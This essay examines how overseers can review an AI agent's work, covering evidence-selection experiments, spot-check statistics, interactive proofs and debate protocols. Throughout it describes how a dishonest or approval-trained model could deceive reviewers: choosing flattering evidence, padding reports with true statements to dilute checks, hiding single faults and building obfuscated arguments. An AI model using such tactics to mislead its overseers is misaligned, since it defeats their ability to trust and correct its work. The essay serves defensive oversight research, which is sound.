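The similar scores came from different behaviour. When senders held two unequal cards and claimed a good hand, they revealed the higher card 96% of the time. When the two claims were unequal, overseers checked the higher one only 65% of the time, and they seem to have been trying to catch liars. They exposed a false claim in 30% of their checks and nearly always rejected when they did. When the card matched the claim, they usually accepted, even if the card was low.

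The journal version, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), suggests that an "illusion of control" may have led people to trust evidence too much when they chose it themselves. It notes that overseers were also not suspicious enough about what senders withheld in earlier experiments where senders could disclose everything. A reviewer who picks a few passages from an agent's record and finds them accurate may make the same mistake.

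Overseers accepted about 28% of bad hands whether they or the sender chose which card to reveal, but the kinds of bad hand they accepted differed. When a bad hand contained a 7 or higher, overseers accepted it 68% of the time if the sender chose the card and 44% of the time if the overseer did. When it had no such card, they accepted it 14% of the time if the sender chose and 23% if the overseer did. A sender who picks the evidence does best with a bad case that has one strong point, as a persuasive but faulty report seems to have.

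Overseers would have gained more by making better decisions than from a change in who chose the evidence. With the best responses to the senders' behavior, they would have been right 82.7% of the time when senders chose which card to reveal and 85.3% when overseers chose. Simple rules would have brought them within 1% of those scores. When senders chose, the rule was to accept if the sender claimed a good hand and showed a 7 or higher. When overseers chose, it was to check the card claimed to be higher and accept if the sender claimed a good hand and the card matched the claim and was a 7 or higher.

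The gap between 82.7% and 85.3% suggests that a skilled overseer might gain something from choosing. But both figures exceed 81.5% (66 of 81), the highest accuracy possible against a sender who makes no mistakes. The students sometimes admitted to bad hands, and those who lied often claimed a total of exactly 11. In the arm where overseers chose, a random check for lies would have been right 79.2% of the time, or 82.0% if it had also required a claimed total of at least 12. A model trained against a fixed review might well learn to avoid such giveaways.

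The 2023 paper, with 540 subjects in all, adds two comparisons. Overseers who saw no card were right 52% of the time, which is worse than rejecting everything, so evidence helped a great deal whoever picked it. When the threshold for a good hand was lowered to a total of 9, overseers were right 83% of the time if senders chose the card and 87% if overseers chose it, a difference that was also not significant. Burdea and colleagues caution that overseers may lose more by giving up control when claims and evidence are more complex than two numbers.

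### One check that reveals everything

In one setting, a single random check can reveal everything the informed party knows. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, imagine a firm that can test a job applicant in mathematics or coding, but not both. The applicant knows both skill levels, x and y, and wants the firm's estimate of their sum to be as high as possible. The firm asks the applicant to report the share p = x/(x + y). It then gives the mathematics test with probability p and the coding test with probability 1 − p.

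Suppose the two levels are 6 and 3, so the honest share is 2/3. If the mathematics test comes up, the firm sees a 6, divides it by 2/3 and gets a total of 9. If the coding test comes up, the firm sees a 3, divides it by 1/3 and again gets 9. Either test is enough for the firm to work out both skills.

The applicant could lie and report a share of 1/2. Half the time the firm would then see the 6 and infer a total of 12, and half the time it would see the 3 and infer a total of 6, so its average estimate would still be 9. For any false share q strictly between 0 and 1, the expected estimate is q(x/q) + (1 − q)(y/(1 − q)) = x + y, so lying gains nothing on average. A higher reported share makes the mathematics test more likely but lowers the total the firm infers from a given mathematics result, and the two effects cancel.

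This works because the applicant cares about the average estimate. But in the card game, the sender wants to be accepted, so lying helps. A sender with 6 and 3 has a bad hand and is certain to be rejected if it honestly reports a share of 2/3. If it reports 1/2 instead, then half the time the overseer will infer a total of 12 and accept.

Carroll and Egorov found that full learning is possible when the sender's payoff is submodular, which means that an improvement in one skill is worth no more to the sender when the other skill is high than when it is low. A payoff that adds the two skills together just meets this condition. Full learning is impossible when the payoff is strictly supermodular, so that each skill makes the other more valuable, as with a salary proportional to the product of the two skills. The firm must also commit to the testing probabilities, because the calculation that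 makes honesty safe would no longer hold if the firm could switch tests after hearing the applicant's report.

A model would be closer to the applicant if its training reward rose in proportion to a reviewer's estimate of quality, and closer to the card player if it were rewarded only for acceptance. That might be a reason to prefer graded scores, although nobody seems to have tested this scheme on a language model.

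### When the overseer cannot commit

Reviewers often have no binding rule for what to inspect, and check whatever seems worthwhile after reading the summary. In *Checking Cheap Talk*, Ball and Gao (2025) analyse this case with a seller who always wants a sale and a buyer who can check one of a product's attributes, each of which is good or bad. They find stable patterns in which the seller names a few of the best attributes without ranking them, and the buyer checks one of those at random and buys if it is good. The buyer knows that the seller is steering but still checks a recommended attribute, because a bad result there is very informative.

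In Ball and Gao's numerical example, a product has four attributes and is equally likely to have any number of good ones from zero to four. Suppose each good attribute is worth £1 to the buyer and the price is £2.33. A buyer who checks one attribute at random buys half the time and gains 33p on average. If the seller recommends three attributes and the buyer checks one of them, the buyer buys 60% of the time but still gains only 33p. At a price of £2, the same recommendation raises the buyer's average gain slightly, from 50p to 53p. Ball and Gao prove that for every pattern of this type, at the highest price at which the pattern holds, the buyer does no better than with a random check.

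Steering therefore needn't hurt an overseer who understands it. But without a rule fixed in advance, the overseer has little control over which stable pattern of behavior the two sides settle into, and the sender may get most of the benefit.

### What carries over to AI review

Some of the advice does not depend on the numbers. The engineer should require stronger evidence from a passage the agent selected than from one opened at random and, before reading the report, should write down what would justify acceptance. Being able to open any part of the record is worthwhile even if the engineer usually follows the agent's suggestions, because it limits how badly the review can go.

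The exact cut-offs carry over much less well. The card player knows that the sender wants acceptance, but the engineer can't be sure whether an AI model is honest, careless or trained to please. Suppose an honest sender shows a random card and a slanted one shows the higher card. If h is the probability that the sender is honest, the chance that a 6 comes from a good hand is (3 + 2h)/(11 − 2h). This exceeds one half only if h is above 5/6, so the overseer would have to be more than 83% confident that the selection was unslanted before accepting the 6. Few people who review AI work have grounds to estimate h that precisely.

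The card player also knows the odds of every hand, whereas the engineer doesn't know the equivalent odds for research reports. Lowering the threshold for a good hand from 11 to 9 moves the best cut-off from 7 to 6, so an overseer who misjudges the standard will also misjudge the evidence. The relative harm of each error matters too. If accepting a bad hand is three times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the overseer should accept only when the probability that the hand is good is above 75%. An 8 drawn at random gives a probability of 78%, which is enough, but an 8 chosen by the sender gives only 73%.

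The largest difference is the number of items. With two cards, the higher one is a 9 in only 21% of hands, so a 9 is impressive. With twenty cards, there is at least one 9 about 91% of the time, so the receiver learns almost nothing from seeing one. The pipe report has 300 statements, so an agent could find an excellent one to show even if much of the report were wrong. An opposing adviser who showed the worst card would restore some of the lost information.

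Ball and Gao's proof also implies a limit on what a sender's claims can add when there are many items. A seller with one bad attribute can say exactly what a faultless seller would say, and the buyer can find the fault only by checking that attribute. With one check and 300 attributes, a product with a single fault must therefore sell at least 299/300 as often as a perfect one, averaged over where the fault lies. Asking the seller better questions does not help, because the seller can copy the faultless seller's answers. Fixing the rule in advance does not help either. A random check is no better at finding that single fault, though repeated random checks do show the general quality of a long record.

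## Spot checks chosen by the overseer

Repeated random checks can show how good a long record is overall, but only if the model cannot change the record once it has access to the list of items the overseer will open. Election auditors have the same problem with ballots, and their procedure can be used for AI work with few changes.

The overseer starts by protecting the record from changes. For the pipe report, the engineer saves the 300 statements, their sources and the agent's log somewhere the agent cannot write to. *RiLACS* (2021) explains that election audits likewise start from a trustworthy paper record of the votes.

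The engineer draws the checks only after the agent has finished the report, using a method the agent cannot predict. If the engineer checked every tenth statement, the agent could put its weak statements in between. In the ballot audit that *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) describes, a secure random-number generator picks the ballots, starting from a seed "chosen using true randomness". For the pipe report, a few dice rolls would be enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes spot checks on AI companies' computing records and suggests that unpredictable checks may also deter tampering, because a company that alters any part of its record risks having the customer check that part.

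The engineer then traces each drawn statement to its source in the saved record, without relying on the agent's account of that source. Writing down beforehand what counts as a failure helps, because someone who finds a slightly wrong number after fifty correct ones will be tempted to call it a typo.

The engineer also has to set the stopping rule before the first check. Suppose 5% of the statements are wrong and the engineer plans to accept the report after twenty clean checks. The report will pass 36% of the time. If the engineer draws twenty new statements after a failure and judges the report on those alone, it will pass 59% of the time. Election auditors may also draw more ballots when the first sample doesn't settle the result, but they use a test that allows for the extra draws.

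### How many checks it takes

Let f be the share of items that are faulty. One random check finds no fault with probability 1 − f, so m independent checks all find none with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. When f is 5%, the chance of missing every fault is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59. The length of the record doesn't appear in the formula, so 59 checks work as well for 30,000 statements as for 3,000. About 3/f checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

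The formula assumes that the overseer may draw the same item twice. Avoiding repeats saves some work in a short record. The table gives the number of checks needed for at least a 95% chance of finding a fault.

| Share of items that are faulty | Checks in a record of 200 items, without repeats | Checks in a very long record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 29 |
| 5% | 51 | 59 |
| 2.5% | 90 | 119 |
| 1% | 155 | 299 |
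| 0.5% (one item in 200) | 190 | 598 |

With one fault in 200 items, sampling saves almost no work. If the engineer checks m items chosen at random, the chance of finding the fault is m/200. A 95% chance therefore takes 190 checks, only ten fewer than checking every item.

A dishonest model can move a report towards the bottom of that table by padding it with true statements. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how this affects what a reviewer can conclude from a pass. Suppose half of all reports are flawless, the other half contain two false statements each, and the reviewer checks five statements at random. If each report has ten statements, a flawed report passes 22% of the time, and a report that passes has an 82% chance of being flawless. If each has eighty, a flawed report passes 88% of the time, and passing raises the chance that a report is flawless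 from 50% to only 53%.

To be 90% confident in the reports that pass, the reviewer would have to check seven statements in a ten-statement report, or 53 in an eighty-statement report. The problem is much milder when the number of false statements grows in proportion to the report's length. If a fifth of the statements are false at every length, confidence after a pass falls only from 82% to 76% as reports get longer. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the arithmetic on bundles of claims from fact-checking datasets, but they assumed error-free checking and used no AI-written reports.

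### Questions that test a whole claim

An overseer can test some claims with much better questions than "is item 137 correct?" The theory of such questions began with *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985). The paper compares an ordinary proof to one written in a book, and an interactive proof to one that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can ask questions at crucial points. The verifier has to trust only "the randomness of its own coin tosses", not the prover.

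One of their examples uses remainders. When a square number is divided by 7, the remainder is always 0, 1, 2 or 4, so 3 is not a square in this arithmetic. A prover wants to convince a verifier of this. The verifier secretly picks a number z from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the remainder of z², and on tails the remainder of 3z². The prover must say how the coin landed. This is easy, because z² always leaves 1, 2 or 4 and 3z² always leaves 3, 5 or 6.

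Now suppose the prover falsely claims that 2 is not a square. Both z² and 2z² leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, each equally often, so the prover can't infer the coin from the message and can only guess. It passes all ten rounds with probability 1/1,024. Anyone could list the squares for 7, but the same method works for numbers hundreds of digits long, where listing them is infeasible.

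The prover must not see the coin in this example. Spot checks require less secrecy, because the agent may learn which statements the engineer drew once the record is fixed. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), reports a later result that secret coins do not enlarge the set of claims that can have interactive proofs.

Zhang and colleagues also use Freivalds' check to show how a good question avoids the single-fault problem. A model multiplies two 20 × 20 tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the product is C. If one of the 400 entries in C is wrong, checking a random entry finds it one time in 400. Instead, the reviewer can toss a coin for each column to decide whether to include it, add up the chosen columns of C, and compare the total with A times the sum of the same columns of B. The two agree if C is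 correct. If a single entry is wrong, they disagree whenever its column is chosen, which happens half the time. With more errors, the chance of detection is still at least one half, so five such checks miss a wrong product at most one time in 32.

The trick depends on the algebra that relates the entries to one another. The statements in the pipe report aren't related in this way, so if the engineer learns that statement 137 is correct, he or she learns nothing about statement 138 and again has one chance in 300.

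### From passed checks to a verdict

Zhang and colleagues adapt interactive proofs to a person reviewing a language model's work. In their example, a conference organizer checks an AI-made schedule of ten sessions for clashes, using a list of 100 requirements. Ten of these require each session's speakers and room to be available. The other 90 cover the 45 pairs of sessions, with one requirement per pair ruling out speaker conflicts and another ruling out room conflicts. The organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the speaker check on that pair fails whatever the model says. Any clash violates at least one of the 100 requirements, so a schedule with a clash passes a random check at most 99% of the time.

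The organizer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, where q is the highest probability that a false claim passes that check. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organizer accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20. For Freivalds' check, q is one half, so the score doubles with each pass and crosses the threshold at the fifth. For the schedule, each pass multiplies the score by only about 1.01, so the organizer needs 299 passes.

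The threshold works because the score of a false claim does not rise on average. The next check raises a score of S to S/q with probability at most q and otherwise sets it to zero, so the average score after the check is at most S. In the same way, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding £20. This bound is the soundness theorem in Zhang and colleagues' paper. It holds even if the model has unlimited computing power and adapts each answer to everything said so far, and even if the number of checks depends on how the review goes.

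But q must be a true upper bound at every point in the conversation, and it stops being one when the model's answers determine what the organizer checks next. Suppose the model mentions that room 3 was hard to schedule, so the organizer makes the next ten checks there, and all of them pass. If the clash is in room 5, those checks could not have failed, so they raised the score without providing any evidence that the schedule is free of clashes.

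The organizer can follow up on answers and still have a guarantee by keeping some checks random. In each round, with a probability set beforehand, the organizer draws a question at random from the complete list, and otherwise asks whatever seems useful. The model sees only the question, not how the organizer chose it. The score counts only the random checks, because nobody can quantify what the follow-up questions would catch.

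That makes each pass weaker evidence. If the organizer carries out checks correctly 90% of the time and every check is random, acceptance at the 5% level takes 332 passes. If only a fifth are random, it takes 1,663. Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with a budget of twenty checks, and note that going through all 100 requirements once would settle the question if nobody made a mistake. Random sampling is therefore unsuitable even in their leading example, for the same reason that it fails with one fault in 200.

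The theorem also covers only a single review of a fixed claim. If a model may revise a rejected schedule and resubmit it, each false submission has another 5% chance of passing. Over fourteen false submissions, the chance that at least one passes could be about 51%.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

If a reviewer raises a false alarm in 1% of checks and rejects at the first failure, a flawless report passes 59 checks only about 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). For it to pass 95% of the time, the reviewer would have to raise at most one false alarm in about 1,150 checks.

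Zhang and colleagues' second main theorem gives the general form. If the budget allows enough checks to reach the threshold, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probabilities that the model answers adequately and that the reviewer checks correctly. The chance can be higher because some mistakes do no harm. Soundness (rejecting false claims) therefore sets the shortest acceptable review, and completeness (accepting true ones) sets the longest. In one of their examples, each check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time, and the reviewer is right about 98% of the time. Any length from two to eleven checks then keeps false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%, but no length meets both targets for the schedule.

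Overlooked faults are a smaller problem than false alarms. A reviewer who misses one fault in ten needs 66 checks instead of 59 to detect a 5% fault rate. It therefore makes sense to have a second person confirm each failure before rejecting a report. If both people raise false alarms 1% of the time, independently, a flawless report passes 59 checks 99.4% of the time. If each also overlooks 1% of faults, the review needs only one extra check to compensate.

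Rejecting at the first failure also rejects many reports that are good but imperfect. A report with 1% of its statements wrong has only a 55% chance of passing 59 checks without a failure, although the engineer might be glad to have it. Allowing one failure in 93 checks raises that chance to 76%, and allowing two in 124 raises it to 87%. Under both rules, a report with 5% of its statements wrong still passes less than 5% of the time.

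All of this treats mistakes as independent accidents with a known rate. An experiment by the research group Ought (2020) gives reason to doubt that. William Saunders and colleagues had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and support the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the claim passed only if every step did.

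The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, and on average they leaned towards believing even false claims. The verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates and where they set the cut-off. Three reasonable-looking settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The setting that accepted the fewest false claims let through one of 25, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones, and the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

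Ought also looked at why judges went wrong. At one middling setting, they accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked the absence of key evidence. In one case, the claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers. Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation could easily show this. More judges would not necessarily help if they all saw the same misleading fragment.

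This was an early, exploratory study with short quotations, and an engineer who can open the full source is in a better position than those judges were. But it suggests that people's errors cluster on particular kinds of fault, and training for approval might well push a model towards those kinds. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the reviewer to be reliable even when a model's answers are accurate but presented so as to be hard to check. An average success rate from a training exercise doesn't show that a reviewer meets this requirement.

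AI checkers have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues report simulations, without human participants, in which a second language model questioned the first and accepted or rejected its answer. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 7 of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6's 47 wrong initial answers and 101 of its 151 right ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted Sonnet's wrong answers more often than its right ones (32% versus 25%). With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, Gemini accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones.

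They also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the science questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences. It accepted 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model and instructed to stay convincing, but this difference could easily be chance. Haiku chose its own questions and used no scoring threshold, so these results do not test the theorems. They mainly show that a checker's reliability on one set of questions poorly predicts its reliability on harder ones.

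A company could instead have a verifier model score each step of an agent's work. *E-valuator* (2025) notes that these scores alone provide no guarantee about how often the final decision will be wrong. It proposes a statistical test that uses past runs with known outcomes to limit false alarms. That limit is reliable only to the extent that new runs resemble the past ones.

### Tasks for which a sample is enough

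A small random sample can be enough to check an election result when only widespread errors would change the winner. Suppose a machine counts a million votes and reports that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45%. To have named the wrong winner, it must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. An auditor compares 59 random paper ballots with the machine's reading of each and finds no discrepancy. If the machine had named the wrong winner, the auditor would find no discrepancy less than 5% of the time. The audit would almost certainly miss a single misread ballot, but one ballot would not change the winner.

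Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, build a general protocol on this idea. They treat a task as a computation that consults an oracle, a source of answers (such as human judgment or the web) that the computation can use but not look inside. The computation is ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. A verifier then only has to rule out that more than a share ε of the answers are false, rather than find every false one.

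In their simplest protocol for robust tasks, the model carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It condenses the record into a short code using a hash tree, a cryptographic structure that makes it infeasible to change an entry later and still match the code. It sends the verifier the code and a short cryptographic proof that the program, given the recorded answers, would ask exactly the recorded questions and produce the claimed output. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random, has the model reveal them, and asks the oracle whether the answers are right.

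If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the verifier has at most a 1/e² chance, or about 13.5%, of missing all of them. At ε = 5%, this takes 40 checks regardless of the record's length, and 80 checks bring the chance below 2%. The guarantee assumes that the model cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against a prover with unlimited computing power, but these require more communication and more work for the verifier.

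The proof about the program matters as much as the random checks, because it catches omissions. Suppose the engineer had written a program that goes through every trial in a registry, queries whether the coating reduced corrosion, and reports the majority answer. An agent running that program could not drop three unfavourable trials, because the record would then lack questions that the program requires. But an agent that decides for itself what to read is not running a written program. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when the verifier has no description of the computation.

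Protocols of this kind require robustness. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol of this kind works for every computation that uses an oracle. When the output depends on every answer being right, as with the conference schedule, a contract with one ruinous clause or a program with one backdoor, the verifier would have to check every answer. An election is robust only when the margin is large.

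Long agent runs are often fragile in a less obvious way, because changing an early answer may change the questions that come later. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a robust computation must end with the same output even when this happens. An agent that wrongly rules out a good coating in its third step may spend the rest of the run comparing worse ones and then recommend one of them, even though only one of its answers was false.

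Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority view of several people. This works well against scattered mistakes, but much less well against a model that chooses where to put the false answers. Suppose the organizer's program asks about each of the 100 scheduling requirements five times and takes the majority answer. A dishonest model can hide a clash by falsifying three of the 500 answers. The organizer would need to check 316 answers for a 95% chance of finding a false one, which is more work than checking the original 100 requirements.

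Human judgment is also an awkward oracle because the protocol assumes that the same question always gets the same answer, and Ought's judges disagreed a great deal about identical steps. If the model honestly records one person's judgment and the verifier later asks another person, the check may fail. The verifier would have to tolerate some failures and draw a larger sample to compensate.

A second type of protocol from Chen and colleagues does not require robustness and queries the oracle only once. It requires the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula in which one false value would force errors almost everywhere else. Any database can be put in that form, but human judgment is less likely to fit it. Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in practice, and they leave the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust for future work.

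Averages over many trials are good candidates for spot checks, provided that no single trial dominates and the overseer decides in advance which trials count. If a task depends on one clause or one line of code, the overseer has to read nearly everything or get help from someone who benefits from pointing out the fault.

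## Debate, where an opponent chooses what else is shown

A random spot check will probably miss a single false statement in the pipe report. An opponent who knows which statement is false can name it, so the engineer needs to check only that one. Debate provides such an opponent by rewarding a second AI model for beating the first in an argument.

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. After training, a model can answer questions without holding a debate.

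"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or the weather. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, Alice would have used it, so the judge can learn something from a short exchange between strong debaters about the arguments they left out. Debaters also have to stand by their first answer, so Bob wins if Alice abandons Alaska and proposes Hawaii.

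The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to refute one part. If the claim is true, both models should do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether it is true in any particular setting.

### Finding one false number

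Counting prime numbers shows how an opponent can lead a judge to a single error. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64. Suppose Alice claims there are 19, and the judge has time to test only one number. The judge asks Alice for separate counts for the two halves of the range, which must add up to 19. At least one of these counts must be false, and Alice's opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge can test.

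| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob calls false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. If Alice had given the true total, Bob's accusations would have led to a number Alice had counted correctly, and Bob would have lost.

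With about a million numbers (2²⁰), the judge needs twenty additions and one test. If only one number were miscounted, a judge who instead tested 21 numbers at random would find it about once in 50,000 attempts.

The judge can read even less if Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points straight to a faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate that for a computation of about a million simple steps, the judge has to read only 23 bits. Twenty give the location of the step, and the other three are its two inputs and its claimed output. Halving, however, also works when the computation is too long for Alice to write out.

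Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long that takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with perfect play, if the game's length is limited. A judge who can check a solution but sees no debate can settle only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

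The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a program that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also point out that halving fails for simulations that involve chance. Alice could choose a slightly lucky outcome at every step and reach a very improbable result without any single impossible step for Bob to point to.

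### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they trained to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of its ink. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

Two debaters then saw the whole image, while the judge saw only what they revealed. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They named their digits, then took turns revealing one pixel of ink at a time, so each chose three of the six pixels or two of the four. They could not lie about a pixel. The judge then decided which of the two digits looked more likely. The liar could try all nine wrong digits in separate games, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of these games.

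In another version of the experiment, the liar did not have to name a digit. The judge picked from all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong one.

| How the judge got its pixels | Accuracy with four pixels | Accuracy with six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| From two debaters, with no digit named by the liar | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| From two debaters, with the liar's digit named first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

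So the judge did better with pixels from two opponents than with random ones, even though a liar chose half of them. The rise from 59.4% to 74.4% is the fairest measure of this effect, because the judge chose among all ten digits in both cases. The rest of the improvement came from making the liar name a digit first. The honest debater could then look for pixels that ruled out that digit and didn't have to guard against the other eight. For the pipe report, this suggests making the agent state its exact conclusion before the opponent looks for evidence against it.

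Most of the lies that still worked were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only ink. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 may be a blank space where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater couldn't show it. Ought's judges had a similar problem with short quotations. An opponent in a real review therefore needs some way to show that something is missing, such as a search of the full record that finds nothing.

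The experiment provides much less evidence about arguments in words. A pixel has no ambiguous wording or missing context, and the judge could not be flattered or tired. The debaters also used a search program rather than learning to debate. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations on the actual judge, which nobody can do with a human judge. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult, but they had only played informally. Later experiments used language. One of them, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

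### What an opponent may leave out

An opponent can show the engineer the three missing trials only if it finds them. Suppose each debater has a 20% chance of overlooking a trial. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 4% of the time. If they are copies of one model searching the same saved files, they may overlook the same trials, and the figure could be close to 20%.

A debater also has no reason to mention a fact that helps neither side. In a debate about whether the coating reduces corrosion, neither model gains by saying that the coating contaminates drinking water. The engineer would have to ask about safety as well, or set a broader question, such as whether to use the coating.

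Debaters keep some freedom in what they show even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a form of debate in which one model must estimate a series of probabilities accurately enough that its opponent can't successfully challenge the estimates. Small slants in the estimates don't affect who wins, but they can convey information about some other matter, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking for slants that persist over several rounds, which narrows this freedom but makes more work for the verifier.

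True statements can also add up to a false impression, as the five favourable trials do. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that dishonest debaters used this tactic in experiments with people. The honest debater had to pick one statement to attack, but every statement was true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer the statements, taken together, supported. The honest debater could then attack the inference, for example by arguing that five good trials prove little if eight were run.

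None of this helps unless at least one debater is willing and able to argue for the truth. If both models give the same false answer, the judge sees no disagreement. Either could in theory win by arguing for the truth instead, but only if its training has taught it to. A model might avoid certain strong counterarguments throughout training, so training never rewards them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out robustly. Irving and colleagues also describe a cycle in which both models become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a model that starts lying again.

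The debaters must also be about equally capable, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Two copies of the same model are equally capable, but they are more likely to share blind spots. A different model might notice other things but could also fail to follow Alice's argument.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Bob could find the false half in the prime-counting game only by knowing the true count for each half. A debater with limited computing power may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that dishonest debaters could often put their opponents in this position. They use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find.

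They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of those statements is false, but if an opponent could always tell which one, they could find the factors. The opponent can offer a proof that the quick test works, but the dishonest debater can answer that one of its steps must be wrong too, without saying which.

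Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. They were more worried by the physics problems in their experiments, because it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied. The debater chooses a plausible supporting claim that would be true about half the time even if the answer were wrong, argues from it, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater has probably assumed a false claim that helps its case, without knowing which one it is.

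Honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of them contained about thirty claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, and neither debater can narrow down where a flaw might be. If one step is false, a judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time, compared with 100% for a sound argument. The opponent has saved the judge no work, because random checks would have to cover nearly every step to find the flaw reliably. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge here can trust only arguments that are short, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

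### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely different combinations of true and false subclaims are. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round, and the process repeats. The human judge decides only the last subclaim.

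Alice earns rewards by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong and in which direction. Suppose Bob gave the subclaim in the last round a 90% chance of being true, and Alice says this was too low. Alice then gains 0.1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and loses 0.9 if the judge finds it false. In earlier rounds, Alice can earn a reward by predicting how Bob's new probabilities will contradict the previous ones. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more Bob's first estimate agrees with Alice's answer.

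Now suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. Bob says this and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. The average is zero, so Bob has defended the truth without locating the flaw.

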